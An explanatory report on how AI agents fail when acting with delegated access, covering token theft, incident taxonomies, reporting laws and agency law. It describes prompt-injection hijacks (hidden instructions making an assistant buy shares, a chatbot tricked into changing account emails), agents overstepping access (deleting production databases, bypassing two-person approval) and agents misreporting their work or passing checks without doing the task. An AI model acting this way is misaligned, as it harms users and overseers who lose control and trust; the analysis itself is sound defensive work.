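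Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and the count of 22 excludes any company that had not yet made a statement.

The thefts were a breach of the delegate, because the intruder copied the tokens and used them directly, without involving Drift's chat agent. In a hijack, a visitor to a customer's website might instead have typed a message into the chat window that led the agent to hand over records it could reach. Storing the tokens more securely would have made the thefts harder, but it would not prevent that kind of hijack.

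In the third incident, an intruder got into Vercel, a website hosting company, through permissions granted to an AI tool. The tool was an office suite from Context AI, with agents that could act in users' other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), the company stopped an intrusion into its cloud systems in March 2026 and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

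According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. Those systems held customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include passwords and keys. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel did not say how many customers were affected, describing them as "a limited subset" and later adding "a small number" of further accounts. It estimated that the tool had hundreds of users across many organisations, all potentially exposed. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

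The two companies stress different failures. Vercel starts its account with the compromise of Context AI, while Context AI points to the employee's grant and to Vercel's Google Workspace settings, which appear to have allowed it. Both failures mattered, because poor protection let the intruder steal the token and broad permissions made it more useful. Neither company lists the permissions behind "Allow All", so it is hard to judge how much a narrower grant would have helped. Shutting down Context AI's servers could not disable tokens the intruder had already copied, because Google decides whether a token for a Google account still works.

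Like the Salesloft thefts, this was a breach. The employee had granted the access for Context AI's agents to use, but those agents did not send the attacker's requests.

### Writing narrower limits into a token

RFC 9396, a standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues that the IETF published in 2023, lets an app attach a structured description of what it wants to do, which is more exact than a scope. In the main example, the app asks to pay 123.50 euros to Merchant A and includes the merchant's account number and a reference. The bank shows these details to the user and then enforces them. Another example names the account from which an app may withdraw money, so a bank could use the same method to prevent the bill-paying agent from withdrawing money from savings.

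*Beyond OAuth* (2026) objects that the user has to confirm every step if each payment needs its own authorisation. An agent that was supposed to pay bills overnight would then have to wait until morning. A bank could instead define a standing permission, such as up to $300 a month to the water utility. The standard allows this because each service defines its own fields. For the same reason, it has no general method of checking whether one request covers more than another, so each bank would need its own rules for comparing them.

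*Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a system that authorises a particular task instead of a type of operation. This suits a task like "send Bob $100", where the user has specified the payee and the amount. It seems less useful for "pay my bills", because the agent has to take those details from the bills, and one of them may be fraudulent.

Stolen tokens need a different remedy. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, January 2025), the IETF's guidance, recommends tokens that work only for a sender who can prove knowledge of a secret, so a thief who copies the token alone cannot use it. This might have stopped the Salesloft thefts, although an intruder inside Drift's cloud environment might have found the secrets too. The guidance considers five kinds of attacker, including people who run malicious websites and people who obtain tokens, but none who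 hijacks a legitimate app by getting it to misuse a token it properly holds.

### Recording who acted

In 2020, the IETF published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, which includes a method for naming an agent in a token. It distinguishes impersonation, where an agent passes as its user, from delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity. A program trades one token for another, and the new token can include an "act" field that identifies the current actor. The bill-paying agent's token would then name the user as the account holder and the agent as the party making the payment. A bank could use this to set a lower payment limit for agents than for people.

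When authority passes through several programs, the token can list the earlier ones as well. These entries help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but Jones and colleagues describe them as "informational only", and a service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. A user who cancels the original token does not automatically cancel the tokens that replaced it, so those may keep working.

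Several proposals try to fill the gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards don't represent the acting party consistently across token types. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to record a chain of actors, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. Both are individual drafts, not agreed standards, and McGuinness's version expired on 1 November 2026.

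*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent two tokens, one that identifies it and one that the user signs. The signed token refers to both the user and the agent, sets limits and conditions such as an expiry date, and can include a summary of the agent's goal. A bank's server could not reliably judge whether a payment served that goal, but the summary would preserve some evidence of what the user had asked for. Such evidence is often missing when an agent oversteps.

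Other work focuses on narrowing permissions as one agent passes a task to another. *AI Identity* calls this scope attenuation and reports that no production-ready token standard yet carries a verifiable chain of delegation. A program can already ask the issuing server for a narrower token through token exchange. *AIP* (2026) calls for letting the holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. The token formats Macaroons and Biscuits allow this, but Kolhe reported in March 2026 that no major identity provider supported them natively.

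Narrowing one agent's token does not restrict another agent that acts on its request, as Kolhe's own example shows. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a demonstration in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent returned a summary with hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares. Kolhe suggests that a narrower token would have made the research agent's attempt to buy shares fail. But the assistant placed the order with its own permission, so narrowing the research agent's token would have stopped the purchase only if the assistant had been required to use the research agent's permissions when acting on its request.

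### Cases A to D under each measure

The original four cases each involve only one agent, so narrowing permissions when one agent passes them to another would not affect them. The table shows how the other measures would affect these cases.

| Measure | A: stolen token | B: fraudulent invoice | C: misread water bill | D: payment from savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token works only with the provider's secret | Stops it, unless the thief has the secret | No effect | No effect | No effect |
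| Token names the agent | Traceable to the provider's token | Traceable to the agent | Traceable to the agent | Traceable to the agent |
| Permission covers only the checking account | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Permission covers only listed billers, with a cap for each | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the cap is below $1,800 | No effect |
| User approves the details of each payment | Stops it | Stops it if the user notices the payee | Stops it if the user notices the amount | Stops it if the request names the account and the user notices |

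In case A, if the token named the agent, the bank would record the thief's payment as the agent's, but the token would at least lead an investigator to the provider. In case D, the user's signed token could show whether the user had ruled out the savings account. But if the user had thought to write that limit down, the bank could have enforced it and prevented the payment.

The caps for listed billers are a crude protection against misread bills. If the cap for water is $300 and the agent misreads a $180 bill, the bank would refuse to pay $1,800 but would still pay $280.

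## How incident taxonomies and reporting laws classify these cases

An incident taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting incidents. A good one lets people count incidents, compare products or years, and match controls to causes. For example, a company choosing between payment caps and narrower tokens needs to know which kind of failure is common, and it can find out only if somebody has sorted past incidents consistently. Most current taxonomies serve other purposes, and few separate hijack, misdirection and overreach.

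### OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and VERIS

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list of ten for AI agents in December 2025. Three of them cover most delegation failures. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises their definitions:

- Agent goal hijack: malicious content changes an agent's objectives or decisions.
- Tool misuse and exploitation: an agent misuses a legitimate tool because of an ambiguous prompt, excessive privileges or poisoned input.
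- Identity and privilege abuse: an agent unintentionally reuses, escalates or leaks access that it inherited.

The fraudulent invoice (case B) is plainly a goal hijack. The payment from savings (case D) could be tool misuse or privilege abuse, since one definition mentions excessive privileges and the other mentions inherited access. The misread water bill (case C) fits none of these categories well. The prompt was clear and nobody had poisoned the bill, so it would probably go under tool misuse as the closest category.

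A further category, rogue agents, covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives as its example the Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's production database in July 2025. PocketOS lost its database in much the same way, so by analogy its agent would also count as rogue, but the borrowed token points to privilege abuse. Such overlaps do little harm in a checklist for developers, which is what OWASP set out to write, but they make the list a poor basis for counting incidents.

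MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. An analyst can use it to describe case B step by step, as an indirect prompt injection followed by use of the agent's tools. ATLAS has no entry for misdirection or overreach because they involve no attacker, so a company that logged only ATLAS techniques would not record an event like the one at PocketOS.

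VERIS, the vocabulary behind Verizon's annual report on data breaches, comes closer. It records who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and what happened to it. One type of action is "misuse", the use of entrusted privileges contrary to their intended purpose, with or without malice. This describes overreach almost exactly, but VERIS reserves misuse for trusted parties such as employees and partner firms. Someone coding the PocketOS deletion has to decide whether the agent was an insider that misused a token or a tool PocketOS was using when it made an error. Case B is similarly hard to classify, because VERIS defines "social" actions as deceiving people and "hacking" as defeating a security mechanism, while the fraudster deceived a program and defeated no access control.

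### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

Two public collections gather incidents mainly from the news. One of them, the AI Incident Database, covers PocketOS as *Incident 1469*. Its labels, assigned by machine from a risk taxonomy developed at MIT, give the main cause as the AI, the intent as unintentional, and the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness". The same model could not have deleted anything with a narrower token, yet the last label suggests that the remedy is a better model. The database also lists similar incidents, which it finds by comparing their wording. Those listed for PocketOS include a game whose AI produced unbalanced play, a security robot that fell into a fountain, and the 2016 theft from a cryptocurrency fund called The DAO. None of these would help someone find other agents with excessive permissions.

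The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies incidents, but it does not present the results as its official view. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists economic and reputational harm and attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task", which would make it a misdirection. The entry also reports significant data loss, which Railway later reversed. It lists real estate as one of the industries, probably because of an error in classifying the word "rental", since PocketOS serves car-rental firms.

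Sources also describe the Meta case differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510* says that hackers allegedly convinced the support assistant to change account emails. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) refers to both an exploited vulnerability and a malfunction in the assistant's security logic, and SecurityWeek called the case a classic confused deputy. A researcher counting deceived agents would include the case based on the first or last description, but might leave it out if it were described as a malfunction.

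### MANDATE: failures that users report

*Babysitting AI Agents*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, builds its taxonomy from complaints on Reddit. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written in eight communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts until they had 15 descriptions of failures from each community, then drew up categories from those 120 descriptions. They then used a language model to search increasingly large samples for failures that did not fit the categories, and reviewed its suggestions. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups.

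A classifier built on GPT-5.1 applied the categories to the whole collection and identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In the largest group (29.0%), agents kept running without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early. Failures to follow instructions or plans made up 26.8%, false accounts of what the agent did or could do 17.3%, and "autonomy boundary failures" 15.7%. The rest were social failings such as flattery (6.8%), exposure of information (2.5%) and passing a check without doing the real task (1.9%).

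Most overreach would fall among the autonomy boundary failures. That group includes acting outside the task (7.5% of all failures), taking consequential steps without asking (4.2%) and bypassing security controls (1.3%). It also includes asking permission too often, so its total does not measure overreach.

To test the classifier, two researchers labelled 95 posts independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

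κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two researchers had an average kappa of 0.71 across the categories, then resolved their disagreements. Measured against their final labels, the classifier had a precision of 0.95, so almost everything it flagged was correct. Its recall was 0.66, so it missed about a third of the failures. It may miss more in practice, because it had already flagged 70 of the 95 test posts.

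The percentages measure what people post about, which is a poor guide to what they experience. In July and August 2026 the researchers gave written scenarios to 73 experienced users of agents, each of whom judged five categories. There was almost no correlation between how often a category appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). Five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control and one of 14 had seen it expose information, while 15 of 17 had encountered an agent that deferred to them against the evidence. Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, any collection of complaints will underrepresent the cases that matter most to a bank or an insurer.

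Case D fits well in MANDATE as action outside the task. Case C may fall outside the taxonomy, because MANDATE excludes failures of pure capability and misreading a number could be one. Case B has no natural place, because none of the 23 categories is for an instruction from an outsider.

### Twelve failure modes from 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, instead used published incidents, starting with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, as they stood on 17 June 2026. They searched by product name, tag and title and removed duplicates. Of the remaining 950 candidates, they kept the 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people. The two collections overlap little: a comparison of 36 entries with "agent" in the title found only six incidents in both. The searches also missed some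 relevant records. In a sample of 280 from the 2,775 records the searches had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that about 230 were missed in total.

Two of the researchers coded 139 of the incidents independently. An incident could have several failure modes. The researchers also recorded whether the agent had high autonomy, meaning it took the lead while people only delegated, approved or watched.

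| Failure mode | Incidents | With high autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 40 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 0.85 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | 0.89 |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 | 0.91 |
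| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 | 0.81 |

These high scores show that people can apply the definitions consistently. But the coders had spent more than sixteen rounds revising those definitions together, so a claims handler with only the codebook would probably agree with them less often.

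The counts cover far more than delegation failures, because about two-thirds of the incidents (453) involved low autonomy and many concerned ordinary chatbots. In one case in the "boundary violation" category, an OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs for about $31 when a journalist had asked it only to find cheap ones. In another, an image tool lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

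The modes describe what people could have known, seen, stopped or undone, regardless of who gave the instruction. Wang and colleagues illustrate "no timely intervention" with both PocketOS, an overreach, and a hijack in which a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. They illustrate "limited visibility" with another hijack, in which an attacker's prompts led a trading agent to send away cryptocurrency worth about $106,200.

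The groupings also split cases of overreach. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Its case illustrates "overextension of delegated authority", while the PocketOS case is placed elsewhere, although that agent also used access meant for something else. These groupings suit a designer deciding where to put a confirmation screen, but they are less useful to someone who has to decide whether an attacker caused the loss.

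### Identity ambiguity and over-delegation

Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) attacked agents that operate a screen as a person would, chiefly OpenAI's Operator, and sorted the weaknesses into seven classes in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*. One class, "identity ambiguity and over-delegation", covers the delegation problem. Identity ambiguity means that a system cannot tell whether the user or the agent took an action. Over-delegation means that the agent goes beyond the intended limits because nothing makes it seek fresh authorisation. The other six classes are deceptive interfaces, execution of an attacker's code, leaked reasoning, bypassed human approval, indirect prompt injection and harmful content.

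In one test, a web page placed a harmless-looking button over a hidden form. OpenAI's Operator clicked the button while carrying out an ordinary request to read a blog, and the click triggered a simulated payment from a signed-in session. The study assigns this test to four of its seven classes. OpenAI has since introduced mitigations.

The class combines over-delegation, which is something an agent does (as in case D), with identity ambiguity, which is a property of the bank's records. Identity ambiguity is present in all four bill-paying cases, including the theft. A count of incidents in this class would therefore mix overreach with every event that left a poor log. The study consisted of deliberate attacks, so it shows that these weaknesses exist, but not how often they cause losses.

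### Three events under five schemes

The table shows how each scheme would classify two real events and case B. The AI Incident Database and Wang and colleagues published their labels for PocketOS, and the other entries apply each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Meta assistant | PocketOS | Case B: fraudulent invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Privilege abuse, or goal hijack | Privilege abuse, or rogue agent | Goal hijack |
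| VERIS | Outsider; social or hacking | Insider misuse, or error | Outsider; social or hacking |
| AI Incident Database (MIT labels) | Privacy and security | Lack of capability or robustness | Privacy and security, or malicious actors |
| MANDATE | No category | Action outside the task | No category |
| Wang and colleagues | Failure goes undetected | No timely intervention | Failure goes undetected, or no timely intervention |

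Some of these labels are compatible, since PocketOS's agent can have both abused a privilege and acted too fast for anyone to stop it. Others are competing explanations. A rogue agent pursues its own aims, an incapable one fails at the task it was given, and an employer's error is the fault of the people who left the token on the machine. Insurers that relied on different labels could reach different decisions.

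The Meta case falls outside MANDATE, which compares an agent's conduct with the expectations of the user who gave it the task. In this case that user was the attacker, and the agent did exactly what he asked.

### When the law requires a report

Reporting laws define their own categories, and a company that misapplies them can be fined. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The organisation in charge of the data must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

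This definition does not require an intruder or a stolen credential, so it can cover all three kinds of delegation failure. Deleting people's car bookings would count as destruction or loss if the GDPR applied to the rental firms. Regulators also treat an email to the wrong recipient as a breach, and an agent can make that mistake too. Disclosure within a company can also count as a breach. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes a separate event in March 2026, in which an agent's inaccurate advice and unapproved action exposed company and user data to Meta employees for about two hours.

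The GDPR requires a report only when personal data is compromised. In case B the user loses $1,800, but the fraudster reads no emails and sees no account records, so there is probably nothing to report. In case A the intruder takes an identifiable customer's token from the provider's systems. The provider would probably have to report that theft even if the intruder never moved any money.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes:

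- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Case B does not meet the first condition, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not paying their bills. A general-purpose coding agent or an account-recovery assistant would normally be outside the list too. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but even under that duty, a loss of $1,800 is unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

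California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower still. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The term covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially increases such a risk.

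A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It can include theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, which sounds similar to a hijack, but a fraudster taking $1,800 per payment would need over 555,000 payments to reach the damage threshold.

All three laws would therefore not cover a hijack that takes money but exposes no data. The GDPR would cover many hijacks that do expose data. A notification must describe the nature of the breach, the people and records affected, the likely consequences and the response, but it need not say that an AI agent was involved. Regulators could not reliably use these notifications to count the breaches that began with an agent following a stranger's instruction.

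### What a record would need to contain

Wang and colleagues list several details that neither of their two source collections records, including the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm. These details would show how well people could supervise the agent. To identify a delegation failure, an investigator also needs to know where the agent's access and instructions came from.

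| Field | Meta assistant | PocketOS | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted access | Meta | PocketOS, by giving the agent a machine with the token on it | The user |
| What the scope allowed | Sending codes and reset links for users' accounts | Any action in the Railway account | Any payment up to $2,000 |
| What the access was for | Helping owners who could not log in | Adding and removing web domains | Paying real bills from checking |
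| Whose instruction the agent followed | Strangers posing as owners | Nobody's, for the deletion | The fraudster's |
| Which check was missing | Comparing the new address with the one on file | Confirmation before deleting live data | Checking that the payee was a known biller |

An incident database needs separate entries for the scope of the agent's permissions and the purpose they were granted for, because an overreach is an action within the scope but outside the purpose. If the database also recorded the source of the instruction, its users could tell whether an event was a hijack, an overreach or a misdirection, and people who disagreed about the label could still use the record.

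Each answer should also name its source, and "unknown" should be an allowed answer. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) repeats as fact the founder's claim that Railway offered no narrower tokens, which Railway disputes. The article also reports that PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. The later recovery made that report out of date, but the AI Incident Database keeps the article as a source for its entry.

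The missing check may be the hardest field to fill in. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which safeguards they described clearly. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent used its tools and 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only 6 clearly described where a person or rule could stop the agent. Only 2 clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and 1 how an affected person could challenge it. Companies may have controls that they do not publish, and the sample favoured detailed documents over typical ones. Still, an investigator with only the public documents will usually learn what an agent could do but seldom what was supposed to stop it.

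## Agency law: when an agent's act binds its principal

A good incident record would show whose instruction an AI agent followed and what its access was for, but not whether the user must honour the resulting payment or contract. When the agent is a person, courts decide this under the law of agency.

American lawyers usually start with the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that is not legislation but that courts often follow. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees to do so. Someone who acts for a principal in this sense is a legal agent.

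### A purchasing clerk and a forged memo

Suppose a company's purchasing clerk has ordered equipment from the same shop for years. A fraudster forges a memo from the finance director telling the clerk to order $18,000 worth of laptops for delivery to an address the fraudster controls. The clerk places the order, the shop sends the laptops on credit, and the company discovers the fraud when the invoice arrives.

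The clerk had actual authority if, when placing the order, the clerk reasonably believed from what the company had communicated that the company wanted it. A good forgery could make that belief reasonable. But Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that the belief must also be traceable to the principal's actions, and the company did not write the memo. The clerk therefore probably lacked actual authority. The company's position would be weaker if it had told the clerk to act on any memo bearing the director's name, because that instruction would have come from the company.

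Actual authority also covers things the principal left unsaid. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant whose boss wants a document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over a $100 one. The boss never mentioned couriers, so the assistant's authority depends on whether the assistant reasonably believed the choice was part of the job. In their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, the boss sets a $100 limit, and an assistant who spends $150 without authority owes the other $50.

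Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. The company gave the clerk the job and paid for earlier orders, so the shop can probably make the company pay for the laptops. A strange delivery address or an unusually large order would weaken the shop's claim.

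DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), in which a record company authorised its agent to hire singers for recitals, but only on terms that made their pay depend on each recital's revenue. The agent promised to pay them whatever the revenue, which was the normal practice. The court held the company to that promise because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit on the agent's authority.

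In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man offered by email to buy old railcars for scrap. His address carried the domain name of Recovery Express, whose offices he shared. He took the railcars away, and his cheque for about $116,000 bounced. The court refused to make Recovery Express pay. Even a night watchman may have a company email address, so the address shows some connection with the company but not authority to bind it.

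A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, the principal is then bound as if the agent had held actual authority from the start. If the company recovered the laptops and knowingly kept them for its staff, it might ratify the order. However, a principal can ratify only what someone did, or claimed to do, as its agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports that the court applied this rule in a suit against five companies over an unsolicited text-message advertisement that another firm had sent.

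Legal agents can injure people as well as make contracts. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer was not at fault. An employee acts outside that scope when pursuing an independent course of conduct not intended to serve the employer, which lawyers call a frolic. Any principal, whether or not it is an employer, is liable for a legal agent's wrong if it authorised or ratified the wrong, or was careless in choosing or supervising the agent.

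### The shop and the fraudster

The forged memo harms both the company and the shop, and a court has to decide which of them bears the loss. Under apparent authority, the company does, because it chose the clerk and could have required a second signature.

The company's dispute with the fraudster is simpler because the fraudster knows that the memo is false and so cannot hold the reasonable belief that apparent authority requires. Suppose the fraudster had posed as a supplier and billed the company for laptops that never existed. The clerk's job title would look the same to the fraudster as to an honest shop, but the fraudster could not enforce the order, and the company could sue to recover any money it had paid. That right is worth little if the fraudster has disappeared, and where an honest shop is also a victim, the remaining dispute is between the shop and the company.

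DeMott describes the typical dispute over apparent authority as between a careless principal and a credulous third party, "linked by a devious agent". When an agent is hijacked, an outsider is the devious one, but the principal and an honest seller can end up in the same position.

### Programs as instruments

The Restatement does not treat software as a legal agent. Section 1.04, comment e, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that a program cannot be a principal or a legal agent because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. She compares it to a typewriter, calculator or fax machine.

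On this view, a user is liable for a malfunction just as for a fault in any other tool, even if neither the user nor the designer expected it. DeMott rejects the comparison with an employee on a frolic. Yao disagrees and argues that an AI agent that substitutes its own goal is on a "computational frolic". The user would then escape liability, and the developer would be liable for a defective design.

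DeMott's position has more support in existing law, but she was writing in 2006 about programs that made deals within limits set in their code. A language model instead infers what a request includes. The Restatement also qualifies its rule with the words "at present", and Kolt notes that the Restatement cites only one article in support and omits earlier opposing scholarship.

### Contracts made by software

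Legislation on electronic contracts reaches similar results without relying on agency. The main state law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws published in 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it.

UETA calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but treats it as a tool. Section 14, as enacted in Maine (Maine Legislature, *Automated transaction*), allows two such programs to make a contract even if no person was aware of the programs' actions or read the terms. Ohio's version (Trellis, *Section 1306.13 automated transaction contracts terms*) also covers a contract between a program and a person. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a court cannot reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make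 it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this by any means, including by showing that a security procedure was effective. An order from a person's own program generally counts as the person's act.

This rule treats a breach differently from a hijack. If a thief uses a stolen token to order a laptop from an honest shop, the order is not the account holder's act, and the valid token is only evidence that it might have been. If hidden text leads the account holder's AI agent to place the same order, it probably is the account holder's act. The shop receives identical orders in both cases, but under section 9 it could probably enforce only the one the agent placed.

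Under Section 10, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can undo the result if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This helps a customer who types 100 into a shop's order form instead of 10. It is much less likely to help a user whose own AI agent makes the same mistake, because the user did not make the error. The general law of mistake would then apply, and it tends to protect the user if the shop knew or should have known that something was wrong.

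The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), addresses unexpected actions more directly. It has legal force only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties agreed on another procedure, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The user cannot avoid this just because the outcome was unexpected. However, the other party may not rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

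This is close to the distinction between the shop and the fraudster. An honest shop could enforce an ordinary-looking order from a hijacked agent, but the person who planted the hidden text could not. The shop would not have to show that the user had done anything to make the agent look authorised.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and *Mobley v. Workday*

Commentators often cite two decisions as early rulings on AI agents. Both are narrower than they sound.

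In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded the customer the difference in fare.

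The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes that the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity. Desai and Riedl quote the tribunal's record of the airline's position, that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate entity and rejected the argument. The tribunal did not decide that a chatbot can make contracts for a company, and the case did not involve a program using a customer's login.

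In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against him when he applied to employers that used it. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as those employers' agent under federal discrimination law. The alleged agent was Workday, a company that can be sued, and the court did not hold that its software was a legal agent.

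In May 2025, the court preliminarily certified age discrimination claims, which allowed other applicants to receive notice of the case. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone, so Baker Botts' *When AI Agents Misbehave* goes too far when it concludes that *Mobley* shows courts will hold companies that deploy AI accountable.

### Whether agency law suits AI agents

Kolt uses agency law to understand the problems that AI agents raise, but does not argue that it applies to them directly. The law's rules on authority are useful because principals can never specify everything they want. Under the Restatement, a legal agent should interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. An AI agent given $100,000 and told to turn it into $1 million on a retail website faces the same problem, because the instruction does not specify which goods, customers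 or risks the user would accept.

Other rules are harder to transfer. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI model "knows". A court could avoid the problem by asking what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have believed. Kolt cites work by Ayres and Balkin that proposes objective standards of this kind. A principal's liability for carelessness is limited to foreseeable harm, and it is unclear whether that limit makes sense for software whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

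Chopra and White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. Chesterman argues that agency law instead stops being useful as autonomy increases, because it presumes that the agent itself can bear responsibility. This objection is more serious for disputes between a user and an agent than for disputes with outsiders. An honest shop, for example, wants payment from the user and doesn't need to sue the software.

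Riedl and Desai find that the computer science concept of an agent only partly matches the legal one. Computer scientists already try to train models to respect limits that users leave unstated, which resembles the legal idea of implied authority. But computer scientists' usual model of an agent includes only the software and the person who sets its goal, whereas agency law also protects the third party. A legal agent who conceals the principal can be personally liable on the contract, which encourages agents to disclose whom they represent.

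When an AI agent logs in as its user, the third party knows who the principal is but not that an agent is involved. A shop that thinks the customer clicked "buy" in person has no belief about any agent's authority, so apparent authority does not fit well. A separate Restatement rule may fit better. It can make a person liable for carelessly leading a third party to believe that a transaction was on the person's account, if the third party justifiably relied on that belief and was worse off as a result.

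A second gap concerns the duty of loyalty, which requires a legal agent to act for the principal's benefit. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn about the lower price. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank the platform's instructions above the developer's, and both above the user's.

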